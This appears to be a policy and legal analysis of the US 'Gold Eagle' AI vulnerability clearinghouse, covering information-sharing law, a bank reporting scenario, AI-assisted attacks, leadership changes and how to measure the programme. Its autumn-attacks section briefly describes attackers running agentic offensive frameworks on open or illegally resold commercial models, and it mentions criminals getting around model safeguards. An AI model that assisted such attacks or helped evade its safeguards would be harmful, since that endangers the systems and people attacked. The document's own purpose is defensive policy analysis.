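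No vendor or operator appears to have publicly promised since then to patch by a deadline. In *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026) advised companies to check before joining whether they could patch faster, and suggested they also look for agreements with customers or others that limited what they could share.

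### The joint guidance of July 15

On July 15, CISA, the NSA and foreign agencies issued a guide for software makers and online services on working with security researchers. It does not mention Gold Eagle or set its terms, but it shows what CISA considers good practice on several of the questions Mayer Brown raised.

CISA and the other agencies recommend that every supplier publish a policy telling researchers what they may test, what a report should contain and how to send it. They also recommend that suppliers acknowledge each report within a set time, such as two to three business days, and consider accepting anonymous reports. Suppliers should assign CVE identifiers even to flaws their own staff discover, and publish advisories that customers can read without logging in.

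The guide advises against blanket non-disclosure agreements and "silent fixes", which are patches whose release notes do not mention the flaw. Customers are less likely to install a patch if they don't know it fixes a security flaw. The guide also encourages suppliers to check that an outside coordinator's policies do not prohibit disclosure. If Gold Eagle's terms permanently barred a vendor from telling its customers about a flaw, they would contradict CISA's own advice.

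It is less clear whether a vendor may warn customers before it has a patch. The guide leaves each supplier to decide who should know about a flaw before publication. It warns that attackers may find the flaw independently during a long embargo, and that leaks are more likely when an embargo has many participants.

Suppliers should also offer researchers a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against anyone who follows the policy in good faith. Without that promise, a Gold Eagle participant that uses AI to test another company's product may risk a claim under anti-hacking law. Under a Justice Department policy revised in May 2022, federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith researchers with violating the main federal anti-hacking law. K&L Gates pointed out that this policy does not prevent private lawsuits or state prosecutions, and that any administration can change it.

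### What the Information Sharing Act covers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, or Information Sharing Act, protects companies that share certain security information with each other or with the government. Lawyers often call it "CISA 2015", though it is separate from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A senior official told reporters in July that the Act made Gold Eagle possible, according to The Record. Officials evidently expected the Act to apply, but a court would look at the Act's wording.

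The Act protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", both defined in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2024). An indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things, including a security vulnerability or a method of exploiting one. A security vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A report on the wolfSSL flaw that explained how to forge a certificate would count as an indicator, even if no attacker had ever used the flaw.

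The word "necessary" limits the protection. An analyst needs the affected version and the steps to reproduce the failure, but rarely needs a product's entire source code or a list of its users. A company that attached either of the last two to its report might not be able to claim protection for them.

A defensive measure is an action, technique or other measure that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability in an information system. A patch qualifies, and so does a rule that blocks connections to a water pump's controller, because the law counts industrial control systems as information systems. The definition excludes measures that substantially harm someone else's system without consent. For example, an update would not qualify if a supplier installed it without the customer's consent and it disabled the customer's equipment.

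The Act's main protections, also set out in the U.S. Code, are as follows.

| Subject | Protection | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss a suit against a private organisation for sharing or receiving the information | Does not cover harm caused by the flaw itself |
| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange the information and help each other deal with threats | Only for cybersecurity purposes |
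| Public-records requests | Federal, state and local authorities must withhold the information | Does not cover the company's own files |
| Regulation | Authorities may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement | Cybersecurity regulators may use it when they develop or implement rules |
| Privilege and trade secrets | Giving the information to the federal government does not waive these protections | Does not make the underlying facts secret |

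The Act does not require anyone to share information or act on information they receive. If an operator ignored a warning from Gold Eagle, however, customers might cite the warning in a negligence suit under other laws. The Act also gives companies no right to information that someone has shared with another company, so an operator that Gold Eagle left out could not use the Act to demand a warning that others received.

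### Reports to CISA, Treasury and Carnegie Mellon

To be protected from lawsuits, a company that sends its report to the federal government by email, web form or automated system must generally use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security. Exceptions cover follow-up discussions about information already shared and a regulated company's communications with its federal regulator about a cybersecurity threat.

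CISA is the safest federal recipient because it is part of Homeland Security, but it does not appear to have said publicly whether Gold Eagle's intake system or VINCE-NT is part of the official process.

A report emailed to Treasury probably would not qualify for the protection from lawsuits. A national bank could argue that it was writing to its regulator, because Treasury includes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. But the Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action, and an unexploited flaw is not an action. The other protections may still apply, since the Act does not expressly tie them to Homeland Security's process.

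The president could remove this doubt by designating Treasury to run a second official process, after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The U.S. Code lists Treasury among the eligible departments. The Act excludes the Department of Defense and the NSA from this role. Public accounts of Gold Eagle do not mention such a designation.

Carnegie Mellon is a private university, so on a plain reading a report to CERT/CC counts as sharing between private organisations. The Act also protects this kind of sharing from lawsuits, and doesn't require companies to use Homeland Security's process. But the federal public-records exemption and the limits on regulators apply only to information that reaches the government. K&L Gates warned companies not to assume that a report through a university platform would count as sharing with the government. The question became less pressing in September, when CISA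 moved new reports to its own platform, VINCE-NT.

### Which agencies see a report and how they may use it

Sharing a flaw under the Act makes it harder to keep secret. The Act requires procedures for quickly passing incoming indicators to seven departments and offices, including Treasury, Justice and the Department of Defense, which contains the NSA. Homeland Security cannot simply hold back a report from one of them. For reports that arrive through the real-time process, the heads of all seven must agree to any controls that cause a delay, and the delay must apply equally to all of them.

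The Act also lets agencies use the information only for listed purposes, such as protecting information systems, identifying vulnerabilities, responding to specific threats of serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes. Breaking into foreign computers to gather intelligence is not on the list. This gives companies a stronger argument against the use of their reports for intelligence than the Vulnerabilities Equities Process does.

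An agency might still argue that an operation against foreign hackers protected American systems. The limits also do not apply to flaws that Gold Eagle's own staff discover, because no company shared them with the government.

### Lapses and extensions since September 2025

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term. It expired on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress restored it in November. After another brief lapse at the end of January 2026, Congress extended it to September 30. The protections had eleven weeks left when the White House announced Gold Eagle in July.

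A short-term funding bill kept the Act from lapsing in September 2026 by moving its expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, September 1, 2026). Both chambers had passed the bill by September 2 (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). The extension was in force by November 2, when banks and utilities were reported to want protection through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

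On November 23, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave December 11 as the law's expiry date. Congress does not appear to have changed that date by December 5, which left companies with less than a week of assured protection.

A long extension has support from both parties. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Paul wants any long-term renewal to ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint concerns past work by the agency CISA. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of confusing the agency with the Act.

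Supporters tried to get around Paul by adding a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill. The House version included it but the Senate version did not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Thirty-five business groups asked the negotiators on November 1 to keep the renewal. The Trump administration also wanted a simple extension. But Congress sometimes finishes the defence bill in the new year, which would be too late to prevent a lapse.

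The Act continues to protect information that companies shared while it was in force. A report sent after December 11 would lack that protection unless Congress extended the Act in time or made a later renewal retroactive. Peters proposed retroactive protection for the 2025 lapse.

The earlier lapses seem to have had little effect on companies that already shared information. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is only one person's impression, but it matters for Gold Eagle, which needs companies to begin sharing through a new system.

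### Contracts and other fallbacks

Without the Act, companies would have to rely on narrower protections, such as the contract terms or government policies suggested by Wiley's lawyers. A contract with the operator of a reporting platform could limit who sees a report and how long they keep it. But it would bind only the parties that signed it, so it could not stop a customer from suing or exempt competitors from antitrust law.

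K&L Gates recommended looking at Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, an older Homeland Security programme that does not depend on the 2015 Act. The programme protects accepted submissions from public-records requests and regulatory use. The definition of critical infrastructure information covers security information that is not normally public, including assessments of how vulnerable a system is.

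A power company's test of its own control system would probably qualify. A report of a flaw in a general-purpose software library might not, unless the sender could connect the flaw to the security of particular infrastructure. Officials must also validate submissions, so the programme probably suits a few important reports better than hundreds of findings from an AI model.

Steptoe told clients in July that VINCE accepted anonymous reports, but that reporters had to give contact details to join the discussion with vendors. Anonymity makes the reporter harder to identify, but it does not make an unlawful disclosure lawful.

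### A bank that finds a flaw in a vendor's product

Suppose a bank runs a vendor's payment software on its own servers. Its security team uses an AI model to test the software and finds that anyone who can reach the login page can become an administrator without a password. The bank sees no sign of an attack. Two hundred other banks use the same software. The bank's contract forbids it from disclosing the vendor's confidential information.

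*The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that giving vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulatory action or lawsuits. The seriousness of that risk depends on who might act against the bank. No public court decision appears to address a report to Gold Eagle, so the following analysis is an inference from the Act and ordinary legal principles.

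The bank has good reason to tell the vendor about the flaw first, because the vendor has to write the patch and the contract is unlikely to forbid that disclosure. Telling Gold Eagle is riskier. The Act protects sharing from lawsuits but also preserves existing contracts, so the vendor could argue that the confidentiality clause still applies. The vendor might also object to the testing itself if the licence forbids reverse engineering. Its written consent would reduce both risks. If the bank told nobody and attackers later used the flaw, the vendor could argue that the bank's silence had made the damage worse.

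Bank examiners look at how a bank manages flaws in its systems and risks from its suppliers. They could not base enforcement against the bank's lawful activities on a protected report, but they could still learn about the flaw from the bank's records during an ordinary examination. The Act would not excuse the bank for leaving the login page open to the internet for a month after finding the flaw.

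The Act does not require reporting to Gold Eagle. But Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) says regulators might eventually regard participation, or at least considering Gold Eagle's information, as sound risk management. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that New York's financial regulator has already advised the companies it supervises to review whether they need to find and fix flaws faster. If examiners started asking banks why they had not joined Gold Eagle, banks would feel pressure to join.

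**Shareholders.** A software flaw gives shareholders little to sue over unless the share price falls, for example after a break-in. They might then claim that the bank had praised its security while knowing about a serious flaw. A report to Gold Eagle would help show what the bank knew and when, but so would internal emails, which the shareholders' lawyers could demand in court whether or not the bank had reported the flaw. These records could also help the bank if they showed that it had acted quickly.

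Customers may sue a bank over a failure at its supplier. FBT Gibbons' *When Your Vendor's Breach Becomes Your Lawsuit* describes a bank that faced at least two proposed class actions within weeks of confirming a break-in at a vendor. The claims included negligence and breach of an implied contract, although none of the alleged conduct seems to have occurred inside the bank.

In the payment-software example, customers could bring similar claims after a break-in whether or not the bank had told Gold Eagle. The Act would protect the bank only from claims about the sharing itself. Before sending a report, the bank would have to remove any personal information it knew was unrelated to the threat. Its best defence to a negligence claim would be that it had promptly closed off the login page and warned the vendor.

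The bank would therefore get most of its legal benefit from securing its own systems and telling the vendor. Reporting to Gold Eagle would add a contractual risk, while most of the benefit would go to the other 200 banks. A cautious lawyer might advise against reporting, which is a serious problem for a voluntary clearinghouse. The bank would have more reason to report if the vendor did not respond, or if participants received useful warnings about other products in return, but officials have not published terms that promise such warnings.

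### When a flaw becomes an incident

If the bank checks its logs and finds that an intruder has already used the login page, it has an incident to report as well as a flaw. The U.S. Code defines an incident as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or an information system without lawful authority. A flaw that nobody has exploited normally falls outside that definition, but it might qualify if attackers are about to use it against the bank.

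A report to Gold Eagle does not replace the incident notices that banks and listed companies must give under other rules. Under a rule that federal bank regulators adopted in 2021, a bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a sufficiently serious incident has occurred. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule gave listed companies four business days to disclose an incident after deciding that it was material to investors.

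The Information Sharing Act's limits on regulators probably would not cover a notice required by another rule, because the bank would not be sharing it under the Act. The bank would do better to send CISA a technical description of the flaw and send its own regulator a separate account of the break-in. If it combined them in one document, it might struggle to show which parts the Act protected.

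## Attacks, leadership changes and the programme's record, September to December 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, warned that AI could transform cyberattacks within months. By late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). AI-assisted attacks increased during the autumn, while the agencies behind Gold Eagle were dealing with a break-in at the Treasury and a change of leadership at the White House.

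### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

On November 3, Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described a surge in repairs, with large technology companies fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and the Linux kernel project patching more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

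Three weeks later, on November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the attacks but gives no count. Organisations in several sectors had reported break-ins by people using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model carry out much of an attack by itself. Security testers originally developed these frameworks to check their own defences. Attackers were running them on cheap open models or on commercial models through illegally resold access. The NCSC considered Artex the most prominent framework.

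The two statements could both be true. Horne was talking about newly found vulnerabilities, whereas the November 24 assessment found that attackers were using familiar weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key or an unprotected connection between programs. The frameworks found such weaknesses faster and more thoroughly than a person would. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might not be. It judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

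Gold Eagle could therefore have stopped few of these attacks. A clearinghouse for software flaws cannot find a key that a company left in the wrong place. It could have helped mainly where attackers used a known flaw that the victim had not patched.

This may soon change. On December 1 the NCSC issued a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models completed the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The institute had not planted a flaw in it, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), so the models apparently had to find their own way in. The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours, whereas CISA's tightest standard deadline for federal agencies is three days. If attackers get models like these, more attacks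 will use flaws that nobody has reported, and finding those flaws first will matter more.

On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Gold Eagle is supposed to help operators in these sectors.

### How long the defenders' head start lasts

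Restricting a powerful model gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. That time ends when someone releases an open-weight model of similar ability, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. On October 16 the research group Epoch AI estimated the delay at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

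Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. An open model with similar hacking ability would have appeared between early October and early November, by Epoch AI's estimate. The NCSC's account of attackers using "cheap, capable open models" fits this timing, but it doesn't show that those models matched Mythos Preview, because the attacks didn't require that level of skill.

Six or seven months is short compared with the time repairs take. Suppose a bank starts scanning on the day it gets a restricted model, and a comparable open model follows 195 days later. The bank needs 30 days to find and confirm a flaw in an open-source library. The maintainers take 90 days to fix it, which is how long Anthropic normally waits before it publishes a flaw. That leaves 75 days to install the patch, which is enough for many organisations. But if the library is inside a router, and the router's maker needs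 another 90 days to test its update, the update arrives 15 days after the open model.

Many maintainers take longer than 90 days to patch flaws, as the patch counts for Anthropic's May reports show. An open model would find some of the same flaws as the restricted one.

The head start is also shorter against criminals who buy stolen access to a commercial model or get around its safeguards, because they do not have to wait for an open one. Defenders get a new head start with each restricted model, but they begin it with unpatched flaws left over from the last one.

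### Break-ins at Treasury and other agencies

On November 24, Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, disclosed that an intruder had accessed "a limited subset of its systems". FinCEN took some systems offline and extended filing deadlines for affected institutions. The FBI and CISA joined the investigation. Greig (2026) reported in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* that investigators had found no evidence that the intruder reached the main databases of bank reports or company owners.

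Nobody had claimed responsibility, and investigators had not publicly linked the break-in to AI. Evidence of AI use was stronger for a CIA break-in reported the same day, in which the hackers allegedly used Artex. At least two other spy agencies also reportedly lost unclassified information.

There is no public evidence that the FinCEN intruder reached any vulnerability reports, and Gold Eagle's reports probably go to CISA's VINCE-NT rather than to FinCEN. Still, the break-in gives companies another reason to ask how the government would protect information about unpatched flaws, especially since Treasury is formally responsible for the programme.

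A week later, on December 1, the House Financial Services Committee questioned four bank regulators about their agencies' own security. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the Fed worked closely with the financial sector to understand how firms use AI to find and patch vulnerabilities. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, said his office used Treasury's security resources and was closely examining its public-facing websites. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, cited the FinCEN break-in as a reason to doubt that the administration took the threat seriously.

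Bracken's account of the hearing, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026), does not mention Gold Eagle. The omission is only weak evidence that the programme had little presence in banking, because the discussion was mostly about the regulators' own computers. Waters promised closer attention to cyber threats from January, when Democrats take control of the House.

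### Who is in charge after November

Sean Cairncross, who had presented Gold Eagle to reporters in July, left as National Cyber Director in November. Accounts of why he left differ. According to Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, he wanted to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats took over the Senate in January. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, cites reports that presidential aide Stephen Miller had pushed for the departure, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job.

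Trump named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the successor on November 19, according to the White House's *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026). Davies was to start as acting director, but Trump then decided to nominate her for the permanent post. A nominee cannot also be acting director, so Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took the acting role and Davies became a senior adviser in the office, as Starks explained in *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* (2026).

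The table shows who held the main posts on November 24.

| Post | Holder | Planned successor |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Director | Jay Clayton, acting | Kirsten Davies |
| Director of CISA | Nick Andersen, acting | Michael LoSapio |
| Director of National Intelligence | Jay Clayton | None announced |
| Head of the White House AI task force | Jay Clayton | None announced |

LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, may not get the job. At a confirmation hearing, LoSapio refused to say who had won the 2020 presidential election. The Republican senator Thom Tillis and the Democrat Ron Wyden then announced holds, which could delay a vote until 2027. None of the leadership changes Starks describes involved the Treasury Secretary, whom the executive order made responsible for the clearinghouse.

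Clayton's three roles could help Gold Eagle in one respect. The programme depends on several departments with no clear leader, and a single official with the president's confidence could settle their disputes. Clayton had already worked closely with the cyber director's office and the NSA, according to a White House official cited in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026).

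The arrangement also worsens an existing conflict. The intelligence agencies Clayton oversees may want to keep using an unpatched flaw, while the cyber director advises Treasury on a clearinghouse meant to get it fixed. While Clayton holds both posts, nobody in the cyber director's office can argue for disclosure independently of the intelligence chief. In *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, Sabin (2026) reports that a senior official said Clayton intended to serve only until the Senate confirmed Davies, so the overlap may be short.

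Former officials were more worried about the turnover itself. One told Sabin that the country had "no cyber leadership team in place". Stable leadership matters for a voluntary programme with no budget of its own, because companies need to know whom to call and whether that person's promises will still hold after the next reshuffle.

The White House was also reorganising its cyber operations and policy, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). It is unclear whether the changes will affect Gold Eagle.

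### CISA's priorities and staff

Andersen set out CISA's goals for the 2027 fiscal year in an internal memo dated November 2. They include understanding how critical infrastructure sectors depend on one another, disrupting major threats and reducing weaknesses that affect many organisations at once, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*. Gold Eagle fits the last goal well, and knowing which sectors depend on a piece of software would help CISA rank the flaws in that software. But the goals are broad and do not guarantee the programme any staff or money.

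CISA had begun to rebuild its workforce. About 400 candidates were going through hiring or security clearance, and Andersen planned at least 600 more hires, Sabin reported. This partly addresses Alex Stamos's August argument that the administration should resume hiring at CISA instead of creating Gold Eagle. But candidates awaiting clearance cannot yet help reduce a backlog, and CISA has not said how many of the new employees will handle vulnerability reports.

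### The September accord and the October task force

The White House started two initiatives between Gold Eagle's launch and the leadership changes. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). In October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that Clayton heads.

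Neither is known to have changed Gold Eagle's formal position. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) says the companies agreed in the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. An auditor might examine how a company handles the flaws its models find, but that would not require the company to report them to Gold Eagle.

The task force may have more practical influence, because Clayton can now raise the clearinghouse with AI companies in meetings about the accord and the release of new models. This is an inference from the posts Clayton holds, and officials have not described such a role for the task force.

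### What Gold Eagle is known to have done

The White House announced in July that Gold Eagle had started taking in and ranking vulnerabilities. CISA described the software in August. On September 9 the Federal Transit Administration told transit agencies that organisations could use it to report, validate and track vulnerabilities, according to APTA Passenger Transport. These statements are good evidence that CISA built a system and invited organisations to use it, but they do not show how many did.

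A brief search of news and web pages on December 6, 2026 found no list of Gold Eagle's participants and no official count of the reports received, flaws confirmed or patches released through it. The most recent official mention it found was the transit notice. The search did not cover congressional hearings or every agency's statements, so it could have missed some figures. Anthropic is the best-documented participant, but the public evidence for its participation is a June promise to take part.

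Secrecy explains only part of this. Officials have good reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw, but under CERT/CC's usual 45-day limit, a flaw reported on launch day would have become public around August 28. Officials could also publish totals without identifying any flaw, as Anthropic does.

Gold Eagle may have had successes that outsiders can't recognise. If it passed a report to a vendor and the vendor released a patch, the advisory might credit only the original finder. The lack of figures is therefore weak evidence that the programme has failed, but without them the public can't check the White House's claim that the system could receive and patch vulnerabilities "at a speed and scale never seen before".

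### How to judge the programme

The number of reports received would be the easiest figure to publish, but it would not be very informative, because a large number of poor reports would raise it. Four other measures would be more useful.

| Measure | What to publish | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Time from report to fix | The median, including flaws that still have no fix | Similar flaws reported directly to vendors in the same weeks |
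| Duplicates removed | Reports that reach a maintainer for each distinct flaw | The same project before Gold Eagle began screening its reports |
| Operators patched | The share of affected systems updated after 14 and 45 days | Similar flaws that Gold Eagle did not handle |
| Participation | Organisations that sent a report or acted on one in the past three months | Automated Indicator Sharing, which lost 65 percent of its participants after 2020 |

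Measuring the time from report to fix only for fixed flaws would make the programme look much faster than it is. Suppose vendors fix three of ten flaws after 10, 14 and 18 days, and the other seven are still open after 100 days. The median time is 14 days for the fixed flaws but more than 100 days for all ten.

The share of flaws fixed also depends on which total is used. In early September Anthropic reported 26,153 findings from Project Glasswing, of which 2,736 had reached its public disclosure ledger and 202 had a fix, according to Garrity. Those fixes were 0.8 percent of all findings but 7.4 percent of those in the ledger. Gold Eagle would need to choose one total and use it consistently.

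A low count of duplicates removed can mean that nobody has looked carefully. Anthropic's ledger listed only two duplicates in September, but the company later found many more and removed them from its November totals. The number of reports that reach a maintainer for each flaw is a better measure, because the aim is to save the maintainer's time. If five people report the same flaw and Gold Eagle forwards one report, that number falls from five to one. CISA should also count the times it wrongly merged two different flaws.

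**Operators patched.** This measure is the closest to Gold Eagle's purpose and the hardest to collect. Internet scans can show how many public servers still run a vulnerable version, but not how many pump controllers inside a water utility's network do. CISA could ask a sample of operators instead. The median time to fix flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities was 43 days in 2025, which gives a rough idea of normal performance. However, most of the flaws Gold Eagle handles will have no known exploitation, so operators may treat them as less urgent.

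The number of patches Anthropic knew about rose from 202 in early September to 629 on November 2, but this before-and-after comparison is a misleading measure of Gold Eagle's effect. Akrites and Athena were also starting work, maintainers had had more time, and the November figure covers all of Anthropic's models.

Comparing Gold Eagle's cases with flaws reported elsewhere is better, but it could overstate Gold Eagle's effect if analysts choose the most urgent flaws, because vendors would probably have fixed those faster anyway. When CISA has more equally ranked reports than its analysts can handle, it could avoid this problem by choosing at random which ones to take and sending the rest straight to the vendors. Any large difference in repair times between the two groups would then probably be due to Gold Eagle.

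The number of cyberattacks would be a poor measure of Gold Eagle's success. Most of the attacks the NCSC described in November did not depend on new software flaws, so attacks could keep rising even if Gold Eagle worked well. They could also fall because companies had started protecting their access keys.
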